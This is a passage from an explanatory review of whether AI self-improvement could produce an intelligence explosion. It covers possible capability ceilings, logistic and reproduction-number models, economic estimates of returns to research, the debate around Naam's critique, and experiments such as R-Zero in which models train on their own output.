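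### What could set the ceiling

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling. They are arranged here roughly by how soon they could matter, from the earliest to the latest:

- The starting system. The first AI to improve itself might lack some ability that further progress requires. Genewein and colleagues suggest one candidate: systems trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data.
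- Training data. Existing data leaves out much that people know but never put into words. The supply of good text is also limited, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it will run out later this decade.
- The algorithmic paradigm. Even the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best possible program running on the same hardware.
- The hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
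- Resources. The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system.

Only the first three seem likely to stop progress within a few years. Genewein and colleagues think AI could reach the natural limits of the current paradigm by the end of the decade, but consider it equally possible that progress continues until then without a major obstacle. The last two are so far above today's systems that they are almost no help in predicting the near future.

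Some of the early ceilings may also be less firm than they look. Simulations and model-generated data could partly replace human text. And if individual models stopped improving at about the human level, companies could still get more research done by running more copies, running them faster and organising them better.

Evaluation is a further limit. A system needs some way to tell whether a change has made it better, and this gets harder once it knows more than its examiners. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Mathematics is probably the easiest case, since software can check a formal proof, while most other fields have no comparable checker. Yet even in mathematics, Li and colleagues report that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model in October 2026 with machine-checkable proofs for many but not all of them,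 and that three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error.

People could also slow the process on purpose. Li and colleagues model a company that diverts part of its AI workforce from improving capabilities to other work, such as safety research. In the undelayed model, diverting a constant share only postpones the singularity. But if the share rises with capability, to 47% at ten times the starting level and 85% at a thousand times, growth slows to exponential. If the share rises faster, growth slows further.

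### How damping produces an S-curve

Diminishing returns of the Jones type slow growth without ever stopping it, so a model needs something more to level off. For exponential growth, dA/dt = kA, the usual addition is a damping term that starts small and grows faster than A:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K = kA × (1 − A/K)

This is the logistic equation, and K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the percentage growth rate is 99% of its original value, so the curve looks exponential. When A reaches half of K, the percentage growth rate has halved. This is the inflection point, after which each month adds less than the month before, and growth falls toward zero as A approaches K.

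Ord suggests treating super-exponential growth in the same way. For instance, if the undamped equation is dA/dt = kA², a similar damping term gives dA/dt = kA² × (1 − A/K). The percentage growth rate is then kA × (1 − A/K), which rises until capability (A) reaches half its ceiling (K), a single doubling away. In a logistic curve, by contrast, percentage growth falls from the start, so careful measurements might give some warning of the ceiling.

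The damping could come from a system nearing perfection, with little left to improve. It could also come from the system's growing size and complexity, which might make each change harder to carry out. In that case, growth could stop far below the best possible design.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

A ceiling can also weaken the feedback long before progress stops. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes this with a reproduction number, a term familiar from epidemics:

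R_AI = χ × a / σ

Here a is the recursive gain, or how much a small improvement in AI could speed up later research. χ (chi) is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, integration and deployment. σ (sigma) is the hardening of the research frontier, or how much harder the same improvement makes it to find the next one. Suppose an improvement could speed up research by 6%, half of that speedup survives, and the remaining ideas become 2% harder to find. R_AI is then 0.5 × 6 / 2 = 1.5. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1, and fades if it is below 1.

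This is closely related to the thresholds in the economic models. If AI does all the research and none of the gain is lost, the Jones-type equation has a recursive gain of λ and a hardening of β, so R_AI equals r. Burtsev's model differs mainly in letting χ and σ change as capability rises.

The delay between an improvement and its use in research limits how fast the effect can grow. A small extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R_AI per cycle, so its growth rate cannot exceed ln(R_AI)/τ, where τ (tau) is the cycle length. With a six-month cycle, the extra gain takes at least 3.6 years to double if R_AI is 1.1, and at least ten months if R_AI is 1.5. The feedback could therefore pass the threshold years before anyone noticed, and fast progress would not prove that it had.

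Burtsev then adds a finite frontier. He sets current capability at 0 and the frontier of the present paradigm at 1, and defines hardening, σ, as 2/(1 − x) at capability x. Hardening is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the frontier and 20 at nine-tenths of the way. As long as the recursive gain is limited, R_AI must eventually fall below 1. The table gives the years from 2026 until capability reaches 0.5 and 0.8, which Burtsev labels artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), respectively. The peak values of R_AI follow from his formulas.

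| Recursive gain a | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.35 | 74.13 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.90 | 24.73 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

With a gain of 0.5, the feedback never amplifies itself, but ASI still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. With a gain of 3, R_AI is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, but ASI arrives 71 years earlier. With a gain of 15, ASI arrives less than six months after AGI. All five curves level off at the same frontier.

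Comparing the rows shows that a brief period of weak amplification can matter a great deal. The dates themselves are not forecasts, because Burtsev set the first row by assuming that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, and nobody has measured a, χ or σ.

Physical infrastructure can limit capability without changing R_AI. In one version of the scenario with a gain of 3, Burtsev assumes ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, while the available compute grows by about a quarter each year. If companies have eight times the compute they need when AGI arrives, they never reach the limit, but if they have only twice as much, the limit delays ASI. This kind of ceiling rises over time, so capability keeps growing, but at the pace of construction.

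Several organisations can also sustain amplification together when none of them could alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances. Together they reach 1.1, above the 1 needed to sustain amplification. Measurements inside a single company could therefore miss a loop that runs through the whole industry.

### New paradigms and stacked S-curves

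Most of these ceilings apply only to a particular way of building AI, and Burtsev accepts that a new architecture or training method could raise them. In his model with a gain of 3, R_AI has fallen to about 0.7 by the time capability reaches 0.5. If a breakthrough then moved the frontier from 1 to 2, R_AI would jump to 2.2, and amplification would last until capability reached about 1.3. AI progress could therefore come in several bursts with slower periods in between.

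A series of S-curves can look like an exponential if each new one starts before the last has levelled off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proves that the growth rate falls in steps when capability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. With three curves, capability grows roughly as e^(3t) at first, as e^(2t) after the first curve levels off, and then as e^t, and it plateaus after the last inflection point. The paper concludes that exponential growth can continue only if new breakthroughs keep arriving.

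The proof fixes the number of S-curves in advance, so it cannot show whether new ones will keep appearing. So far they have. Genewein and colleagues attribute the past decade's steady gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes that build on one another, rather than to a few breakthroughs. They also note that later stages of training, which rely partly on synthetic tasks, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. But investment was growing rapidly over this period and may have paid for many of the new curves.

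Cycle time also matters for new paradigms, on a longer scale. Suppose each new paradigm raises the ceiling tenfold. If one arrives every five years, long-run growth is exponential. Growth is super-exponential if the intervals get shorter, and slower than exponential if they get longer. Ord's theorem applies here too, with each paradigm counted as one round.

Whether AI would shorten these intervals is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to look harder for new paradigms once the current one reaches its limits, and think that even AI systems short of AGI could speed up the search. But if AI is better at refining a paradigm than at finding a new one, companies could exhaust each paradigm quickly and then wait a long time for the next. Progress would level off during the wait, and nobody could tell from the curve alone whether it had reached a final ceiling or only paused.

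## Estimates of how strong the feedback loop is

The models do not determine the size of r, the return to research. The oldest evidence comes from ordinary industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones (whose 1995 equation underlies the models), Van Reenen and Webb compared productivity growth with growth in research effort, both in the US economy as a whole and in particular industries. In every case they examined, steady progress required more and more researchers. By the time of the study, for example, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

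This shows that β is above zero, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because the threshold depends on r. An 18-fold rise in research effort is about four doublings. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort, so r was far above 1 even as ideas about chips got harder to find.

For the economy as a whole, r looks much lower. Bloom and colleagues measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital don't explain. They estimated research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Their own central estimate of r, from a slightly different method, was 0.32. With r that low, fully automated research would speed up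 at first and then slow down.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the same data with a model that allows for random ups and downs in productivity, and got 0.25. They also found that the data hardly support any estimate, because productivity and research effort rose so closely together that 66 yearly observations provide about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent ones would. A standard test could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Accepting a value around 0.3 therefore depends on already believing that research drives productivity.

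### Estimates for software

Software should be a closer guide to AI, and the chess program Stockfish has unusually good records. Erdil and colleagues converted its Elo gains from 2013 to 2024 into efficiency gains, based on how many Elo points a faster computer adds. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, where volunteers' computers try out proposed changes. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the plausible range, about 0.5 to 1.1, includes the threshold.

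Simply dividing the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in the number of tests (23%) would have given a very different estimate of r, 2.4. But this method works only once both are growing steadily. If r is 0.83, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so the 55% rate would have had to fall.

Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four other fields. They counted the authors publishing in each field and used Bayesian inference, starting with a deliberately wide range for r (0.03 to 37) and narrowing it using the data. The table gives their results.

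| Field | Data on progress | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | yearly productivity, 1948–2014 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if research helps at all |
| Stockfish | 255 measurements, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | efficiency doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
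| Reinforcement learning | doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges in the last four rows cover 90% of the probability. Only the range for SAT solvers (programs that look for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions) lies entirely above 1. The doubling time for SAT solvers is also the least direct estimate. Erdil and colleagues took it from a study which found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware efficiency doubled every two years. With one observation per field, they could not check whether the Jones-type equation fits.

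These are also fields where somebody thought progress was worth measuring, so they may not be typical. Forethought cites a broad survey that found nearly half of algorithm families had hardly improved on large problems over several decades.

### Estimates for language models

Forethought's own estimate relies mainly on data about language models. Forethought cites an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. That figure excludes improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, some of which are worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute in particular domains. The cost of running a model of given quality had halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, although cheaper chips and thinner profit margins account for some of this.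 Forethought chooses a figure between the two and assumes that training efficiency and running efficiency both double every six months.

It then compares this rate with growth in the number of human researchers and concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster, which puts r above 1. Forethought's follow-up simulations use a central value of 1.2 for r and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Small changes in the inputs can move the result across the threshold. If research effort has tripled every year, roughly as fast as staff numbers have grown at the leading companies, a six-month doubling time gives an r of 1.26, but an eight-month doubling time gives 0.95. Across the full range of five to 14 months, r falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

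Whom to count matters as much. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field, a narrow count, such as the staff of a few leading projects, often grows much faster than a count of everyone in the field. If the important ideas come from the whole field, the relevant effort has grown more slowly than effort at the leading companies, and r is higher. Forethought also thinks efficiency understates progress, because models have gained abilities that no earlier model had at any price.

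An opposite error makes r look too high. Compute for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, so an estimate that counts only researchers credits them with gains that may have come from the extra experiments.

### How far labour can replace experiments

How much a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back AI researchers depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the σ for hardening in Burtsev's model). The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case the scarcer one limits output.

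Suppose labour and experiments start out equally important, and AI then multiplies the labour by 100 while experiments stay fixed. Total research input rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is 0.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI research. Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and compared changes in the companies' use of labour and compute with changes in their relative price. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more compute per researcher.

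In the baseline version of the estimate, which counts total research compute, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a software-only explosion could continue despite a shortage of chips. The other version counts experiments at the scale of the largest current models. In that version, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is about 0, which means extra labour can do almost nothing to make up for a lack of compute.

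The two versions conflict because frontier models keep growing. If a company's compute triples while the largest training run becomes four times as big, the company can run a quarter fewer full-scale experiments. Each full-scale experiment gets more expensive even though chips get cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments this way, the number per researcher hardly changes with the price, which is what a σ near 0 means.

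Which version is right depends on how much small experiments reveal about large models, and we can't determine that from spending data. The data are also thin, especially on research compute and wages. Even a good estimate would describe companies where the number of people and chips grew together. Full automation could multiply labour a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed the same, and no company in the data has experienced that. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue for deliberate tests instead, since experts still disagree widely about both diminishing returns and the role of compute.

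### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. Their main model assumes that a better algorithm has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, whether the training run is large or small. They also tried versions in which better algorithms change how fast performance improves with scale, but found this effect negligible.

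Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations experimentally and reached the opposite conclusion. They tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, they found that these accounted for less than a factor of ten. Other innovations described in the literature accounted for less than another factor of ten.

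Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one step at a time, to the transformers that language models use now. Another was the Chinchilla rule, a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain when they counted these changes at the scale of frontier models.

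The disagreement may come from the kind of data each team used. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted their model to published systems, which grew larger over time. This makes it hard to tell whether a gain grows with compute or with time. Experiments can vary the algorithm and the scale separately, so they are better evidence on this question.

Cunningham and colleagues infer from the experimental results that pretraining efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort tripled each year, r would be 0.83 at the frontier and 0.37 for small models. Neither figure exactly describes AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips, who would stay at today's frontier scale but could not move to a larger one. Gundlach and colleagues think a limit on compute would make new algorithms harder to discover and to exploit. But academic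 laboratories already develop algorithms suited to small training runs, at least to some extent.

### A threshold in ECI points

Cunningham and colleagues combined several of these estimates in a rough calibration published in September 2026. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if three numbers multiply to more than 1. They had estimates of two, r and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, so they could work out how large the third, the response of research effort to AI capability, has to be.

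They estimate that r is about 1 by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, according to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, and so have the leading companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips, a proxy for experimental compute.

They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate how much capability rises with efficiency. Across models, a doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points (about 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of e, or roughly 2.7). They assumed that better algorithms help exactly as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute.

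If r is 1, research effort has to rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each ECI point. Each point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which makes the next improvements enough harder to find to cancel out a 15% rise in effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

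No one has measured that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues used a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

The same comparison works in effective compute instead of ECI points, since 16 points are worth about a 12-fold increase. With r at 1, research effort would also have had to rise about 12-fold to keep growth from slowing, but even the staff's own estimate is only fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase is 56% of a 12-fold increase, so the loop's strength is 0.56, compared with a threshold of 1.

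### What changes if the inputs are wrong

The table changes one input at a time. "Loop strength" is the product of the three numbers.

| Change | r | Effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |
| Research effort only doubles each year | 1.6 | 10% | 0.89 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.4 | 42% | 0.21 |
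| A 2.7-fold increase in compute adds 4 ECI points | 1.0 | 25% | 0.35 |
| Uplift is twofold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift applies to a third of research effort | 1.0 | 15% | 0.19 |

Anson Ho of Epoch AI published the tenfold estimate, which covers every stage of training, not just pretraining, and would be enough to reverse the conclusion. The 1.5-fold figure is the small-scale rate that Gundlach and colleagues found. The loop's estimated strength can therefore range from a fifth of what is required to more than what is required, depending on which existing estimate of algorithmic progress is used.

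The ECI slope could be too high, because larger models also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, and a simple comparison across models may count some of the gains from algorithms as gains from compute. The fifth row shows the result with a slope of 4, chosen only as an example. If algorithmic gains depend on scale, it is also wrong to assume that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect on capability.

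The fourfold uplift is more likely to be too high than too low. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to labour, while research spending also goes on chips. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's share of research effort is the same, quadrupling labour raises total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per ECI point.

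The estimate of r divides growth in efficiency by growth in effort, which is accurate only if the growth rate of efficiency is constant. The estimate is too low if that rate is rising and too high if it is falling. For Stockfish, this method was off by a factor of three. An error of that size here would raise the threshold from 15% to about 45%, or lower it to 5%.

There is good reason to doubt that growth is steady now. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference, meaning running models to write code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. If such inference makes up 5% of a company's research spending and grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples, research effort grows about 3.6-fold. If efficiency still only tripled, r would be 0.86 and the threshold about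 18%. But efficiency may also be growing faster, and the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use dates from 2024, before the growth OpenAI reported.

Rising inference use also affects the hardest number to measure, the response of research effort to capability. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it as γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers and γ (gamma) is the value of one ECI point compared with running more copies. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running models imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.3, the loop reaches the threshold once AI researchers account for 51% of research spending, but if γ is 0.15, even 100% falls just short. No company has published its value of S, and the studies behind γ predate today's agents.

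Finally, 9% is an average over 16 points, but the strength of the loop now depends on the effect of the next point. If the uplift had been only 1.5-fold after the first eight points, each of the last eight would have added about 13%. If all of the gain had come in the last eight, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. *Economics of recursive self improvement*, a METR note from July 2026, calls this effect the most uncertain link in the loop and does not rule out a substantial acceleration.

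The feedback loop could strengthen suddenly as AI replaces people in research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't fully substitute for one another. In this model, better technology makes AI labour cheaper and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Those tasks soon limit the gains from cheaper AI labour alone, so a lasting acceleration depends on how fast their share shrinks. Even precise data on algorithmic efficiency can't be used to estimate that rate. The model leaves out shortages of compute, which could stop the acceleration even after AI can do every task.

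### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, gives a much lower estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures show a shortfall of less than a factor of two.

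The table shows how the same formula can produce a gap as wide as Naam's. If a fourfold uplift applies only to labour, and labour is a third of research effort, the loop is 5.3 times too weak. With a twofold uplift, it is 10.7 times too weak. This illustration uses published inputs and is not Naam's own working, but both inputs are easy to defend. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and a company that spends most of its research budget on chips has less to gain from faster staff. Naam's range for the loop's present strength is therefore at least as plausible as 0.56.

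He also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reviews the debate that followed. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support Naam's side. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more research money than the last, and their model suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. This supports Naam less than it seems to, because costs rise in any model with β above zero, including the ones that end in an explosion. Costs also rose in chip research, where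 r was about five.

In November, METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that AI had caused most of it. This makes one of Naam's arguments harder to defend, since in September he saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up. If METR is right, the feedback loop is already having a visible effect, though it could still be far from strong enough to sustain itself.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes that present returns are a guide to future ones. In an essay that Smith quotes, Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within a few years. He argues that in both fields models can practise on problems with checkable answers, and that much of the progress comes from persistence and combining known ideas. He expects algorithmic progress to become radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers.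 In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity.

The comparison with mathematics is a good reason to expect AI to take over more research tasks soon, but it doesn't show that the returns will be high enough. Checking a proof takes little compute, while checking an idea about training may take a large experiment. Patel's argument is therefore stronger if Whitfill and Wu's baseline is right than if their frontier version is.

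Much of the gap between Naam and Forethought comes from measuring the loop at different times. The shortfall of five to ten describes laboratories where people still do much of the work. Forethought considers what would happen after AI had taken over all of it, when AI labour would no longer be a small part of research effort. The γ estimates give a rough idea of how much this could change the loop, since they imply that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth one to two doublings in the number of AI researchers. If research effort were half AI researchers and half experiments, the loop's strength would be about 0.5 to 1.0 with r at 1, and about 0.6 to 1.2 with Forethought's r of 1.2.

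## Experiments in which models train on their own output

In a whole company, people, chips and models all change at once, which makes the feedback hard to isolate. It is easier to study a smaller loop in which a model answers problems, trains on the answers that look best, and repeats. Researchers have run such loops for up to 15 rounds. Most show a large gain in the first round and smaller gains in the next few, followed by a plateau or a decline. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, take this pattern as a sign that today's systems are below some threshold for lasting self-improvement.

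### One round of R-Zero

Early methods for training a model on its own output relied on human-written problems. STaR (2022) had a model write out its reasoning, then trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. In self-rewarding training (2024), the model also graded its own answers. In more recent methods, the model writes the problems too.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, make two copies of a language model: a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. One round has four steps:

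1. The Challenger writes problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is highest when the Solver agrees with itself half the time. Problems worded like others in the same batch earn less.
2. The newly trained Challenger writes 8,000 problems. The Solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key.
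3. A filter keeps only the problems on which three to seven of the ten answers match the key. The rest are probably too easy, too hard or badly posed.
4. The Solver trains on the remaining problems, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the key and 0 for any other.

Nobody supplies a problem or a correct answer at any point, so the Solver's majority vote is the only judge of its work.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The figures for the larger model come from the *R-Zero* project page. The last column shows how many of the smaller model's answer keys Google's Gemini judged correct.

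| Round | 4B score | Change | 8B score | Change | 4B answer keys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.58 | | 49.18 | | |
| 1 | 48.06 | +5.48 | 53.39 | +4.21 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.44 | +0.38 | 53.84 | +0.45 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.12 | +0.68 | 54.69 | +0.85 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.52 | −2.60 | | | 42% |

The first round produced about five-sixths of the smaller model's total gain. Some of that gain came from practice alone, since training on problems from an untrained Challenger raised the score to 44.36. Larger models kept improving for longer, while one with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after a single round.

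Two teams have run R-Zero for longer on the same 4-billion-parameter model. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran it for ten rounds. In their measurements, the model's score rose from 46.17 to a peak of 49.10 in round three, then fell to 34.60. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran it for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in round four and began its main decline in round nine.

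Most loops for other skills also level off. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to use a search engine. Its models peaked within about 50 training steps, and later rounds added little or nothing. SPIF, the loop in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), levelled off after the third of six rounds. The paper explains this by showing that such self-play is a form of imitation, which has an upper limit.

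One exception is a larger model in *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to call software tools. It was still improving after five rounds, while the smaller models typically peaked around round three. Another is *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images that they generate themselves. An 8-billion-parameter model's score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and average accuracy reached 56.6% after two more. But five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, since R-Zero also improved for three rounds before declining.

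### The gap between judging and answering

A model can learn from its own answers only if it can pick out the better ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability as the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model selects − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model answers a problem 100 times and gets it right 40 times. It then selects the 50 answers it rates highest, and 25 of those are right. Accuracy is 50% among the selected answers and 40% overall, a gap of ten percentage points. Training the model to imitate the selected answers can raise its accuracy to about 50%. If the selected answers were no better than the rest, the gap would be zero and training on them would not raise its accuracy.

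Each round tends to narrow the gap, because the model learns to produce the kind of answer it already rates highly and so rejects fewer of its own answers. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to about zero within a handful of rounds. When they used one model to judge another's answers, the gap was larger if the judge was more capable and smaller if the model giving the answers was more capable. Self-training therefore slows down when it improves a model's answering faster than its judging.

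Some models can't begin to improve by training on their own output. Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, for example, gave a fair number of correct answers, but under nearly all the judging methods, the answers they selected were no better than the rest.

### Sharpening what is already there

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse training that rewards a model for matching its own most common answer to a problem. If training fully optimised this reward before each new vote, it would multiply the odds of that answer (the probability of giving it divided by the probability of not giving it) by the same constant every time. With a constant of 3, a probability of 40% would rise to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. Real training moves the probability in the same direction, but only part of the way at each step.

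He and colleagues prove that the model ends up always giving the answer it gave most often at the start. The proof assumes that the most common answer never changes and that each update makes it more common. If that answer is right, accuracy on the problem rises, for example from 40% to nearly 100%, although the model could already produce the answer. If it is wrong, a model that occasionally got the problem right stops doing so. For a fixed set of problems, the loop therefore cannot raise accuracy above the share of problems on which the model's most common initial answer was right.

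The experiments largely fit this account. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. Training changed whether the model's main answer was right for only three of them. For the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

Accuracy rose and then fell under all five methods of rewarding a model for agreement or confidence. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding average confidence per word led to repetitive text. Even with the most stable settings, training with majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. In these runs the reward could keep rising while accuracy fell, so the decline could not be detected from the reward alone.

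Sharpening can still help a model solve problems it wasn't trained on. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on six problems where the rewarded answer was usually wrong. Each time, the model learned to solve two unrelated problems that it had got wrong before. Sharpening may therefore bring out abilities that a model has but rarely uses, so early gains in these loops can be real even if they have a limit.

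### Bad problems and lost variety

Training also changes the problems the model generates for itself. Li and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to check samples of R-Zero's problems for missing conditions, contradictions and other defects. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five.

The filter made this worse, and only 27.6% of the problems it kept were valid. This is probably because a problem with no proper answer splits the vote, which makes it look ideally difficult. To test whether defective problems do harm, Li and colleagues trained one model on 1,273 problems, 507 of them defective, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those 507. The first model scored 46.54 and the second 49.91.

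The problems also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the sample in round one and 69% in round five. R-Zero penalises similar wording, but the Challenger could set the same task again in different words.

Wang and colleagues measured the loss of new material more directly. After each round, they fitted a small language model to that round's problems and answers, then tested how much worse it predicted the next round's than those it was fitted to. The difference reached zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked. After that, the Solver trained mostly on material similar to what it had already seen.

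Variety matters in the answers too, because a judge can't pick a better answer if they are all the same. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which repeated training made models more likely to be right on the first attempt, but made their answers less varied and their performance on unfamiliar problems worse. Scores can therefore rise while the next round of training has fewer different answers to choose from.

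Wrong answer keys are another possible cause, since training on them teaches the Solver to repeat its mistakes. But Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong keys explain the whole decline. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when 71% of its keys were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% of its keys were right.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the deeper cause may be model collapse, in which training on model-generated data makes models lose variety or amplify their own biases. If one sentence in a thousand uses a certain expression, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on a sample without it may never use it. In that case, each later model trained only on its predecessor's output will miss it too.

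Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on their own output collapse if that output replaces the original human data, but not if developers keep the human data and add to it. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping. The two findings are compatible, since keeping human data could prevent a decline without guaranteeing further progress.

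R-Quest, which Li and colleagues designed to replace R-Zero, shows how much a self-training loop can gain from better safeguards. The Solver first learns to recognise defective problems from examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled, and these examples remain a small part of the training data in every later round. The loop rejects problems that the Solver considers defective, and an unchanged copy of the base model helps to discourage repeated problems.

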